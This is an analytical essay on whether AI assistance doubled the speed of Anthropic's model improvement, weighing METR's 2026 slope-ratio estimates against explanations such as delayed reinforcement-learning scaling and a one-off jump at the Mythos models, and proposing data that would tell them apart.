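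From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with much better access than outsiders usually have. They reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

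This is good evidence of a speed-up, but it doesn't show whether the ratio is above 2. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that it is.

METR also repeated the calculation with other reasonable methods, and the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 is close to no change, yet the earlier 95% interval excluded anything below 1.5. That interval accounts for noise within one analysis but not for differences between analyses, so it understates the uncertainty. The range across methods isn't a confidence interval, because nobody has said how plausible each method is. Overall, METR judged the true ratio to be around 2, but said that something nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

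When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scores that were too low just before the break would make the earlier slope too shallow and exaggerate the speed-up, whereas a steady difference in benchmark tuning would mainly shift Anthropic's whole line.

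METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public AECI chart is therefore only part of the case for a doubling, and perhaps not the strongest part.

Anthropic and METR disagreed earlier over a ratio close to 2. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had not yet sped up the company's research by a factor of 2. METR read the private version, in which one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes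 that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risk from them was low. With intervals as wide as METR's, 1.97 and 2.03 are indistinguishable, so a rule that treats them differently will often depend on noise.

### One break per company

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with a comment added after METR's report, accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the usual explanation. The slope of the industry-wide frontier roughly doubled in 2024. When nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, that speed-up appeared in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. Anthropic had its own break in late 2025, also of about twofold, and it is visible in the public ECI without AECI or any internal models.

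Each company's rate of progress seems to have doubled only once, at different times. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the frontier to be moving at four times its original rate, but it is not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both doublings had the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

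This is a serious alternative, and METR partly allows for it. METR thinks factors other than AI assistance probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, although it guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. But Anthropic already had models in early 2025 that reasoned before answering, well before its break, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up the training long after introducing the method. nostalgebraist also describes the data as sparse and noisy, which makes it hard to rule out a smaller break for Anthropic in 2024.

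The industry-wide frontier can bend even when every company improves at a constant rate. Suppose one company's index rises by 10 points a year, and a rival starts 8 points behind but gains 18 a year. After a year, the rival takes the lead, and the frontier's slope rises from 10 to 18 points a year. An analyst who fits only the record-setting models will correctly find a bend, but would be mistaken to look for an event that sped up research that year. Fitting each company separately avoids this problem but leaves fewer models per fit.

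### A jump and a smaller change in slope

Alternatively, much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration may have been a one-off jump. Mythos, a new family of Anthropic models, scored far above the company's Opus models, which had been its largest until then. If the jump came from a larger model, later progress might continue at the old rate from a higher level.

Mowshowitz considers a step at Mythos with no change in slope a valid reading of the public models alone. The internal models make that reading much less plausible, because they kept improving faster than the old slope predicts. Adding them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

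dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a combination of the two. Using an AI coding tool to redraw METR's AECI chart, dprkay fitted a jump at Mythos together with a change in slope. The data matched this quite well with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. If the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos was ready, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, the ratio was 1.69.

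| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Haiku system card, as reported by Mowshowitz | about 1.7 |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

Both of dprkay's ratios are well inside METR's interval, so the chart alone can't rule them out. But dprkay fitted them to a small public chart, by eye and by a hand-picked rule, and chose the jump date after seeing the scores. Fitting an extra constant for the jump also leaves less information for estimating the other parameters, as it did for loss curves. dprkay acknowledges that the pattern might be noise.

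The chart probably contains fewer independent models than points. Two internal models share release dates with public ones, and dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. If dprkay is right, counting every version as a separate model makes the interval too narrow.

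METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a point that *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also emphasises. This makes a pure compute explanation unlikely, but Mythos could still stand well above the latest Opus model if compute had grown at its usual rate overall. As dprkay points out, some Opus models might have received less compute than the trend would suggest, and Mythos might have returned to the trend.

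### What data would separate the explanations

Collecting more scores of the same kind would be a slow way to find out whether there was a jump. dprkay's slopes for the Mythos period are 27 to 29 points a year, and METR's trend is 29, so the two explanations predict almost the same future progress. With a scatter of 2 points per model, distinguishing a slope of 27 from one of 29 with 80% power would take about 94 models over one year, or 24 over two years. This assumes that the slope stays constant, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up the research.

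The explanations' predictions differ more for the months between October 2025 and Mythos. If the slope doubled in October, scores for models trained in those months should rise further above the old line each month. If most of the gain came from a jump, scores should stay near the old line until Mythos. Scores for more internal models from that period, each from a separate training run, would therefore be more useful than scores for future models.

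Knowing each model's training compute would also help. If Mythos jumped because it was larger, its advantage should shrink in a comparison with models trained on similar compute. An Opus-sized model trained with the newest methods would be a cleaner comparison, but only if it did not learn from Mythos's outputs. For Anthropic's models other than Mythos, dprkay's recent trend is 34.8 points a year, which is steeper than the Mythos trend. If that continued for long, the smaller models would overtake the larger ones, and dprkay suggests that the smaller models may be catching up partly by learning from Mythos.

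OpenAI's recent models offer the best test of nostalgebraist's explanation. OpenAI's slope already changed with reasoning models in 2024, so a second change would need another cause. If AI assistance sped up Anthropic, OpenAI should also accelerate again once its own researchers rely heavily on AI. If OpenAI's slope stays where it was after 2024, the delayed effect of reinforcement learning becomes a better explanation for Anthropic. The comparison needs the same benchmarks for both companies, ideally including internal models, because Anthropic's public models alone gave a different impression from the full set. It would also help to know when and by how much each company scaled up its reinforcement learning.

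All of these tests depend on benchmarks that can still distinguish the strongest models. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say that public models' research abilities are getting harder to measure. Ho and colleagues suspect that their index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have scored well on them yet. An analyst who adds new benchmarks has to score some older models on them, including several from before the suspected break, as with a change of held-out text.
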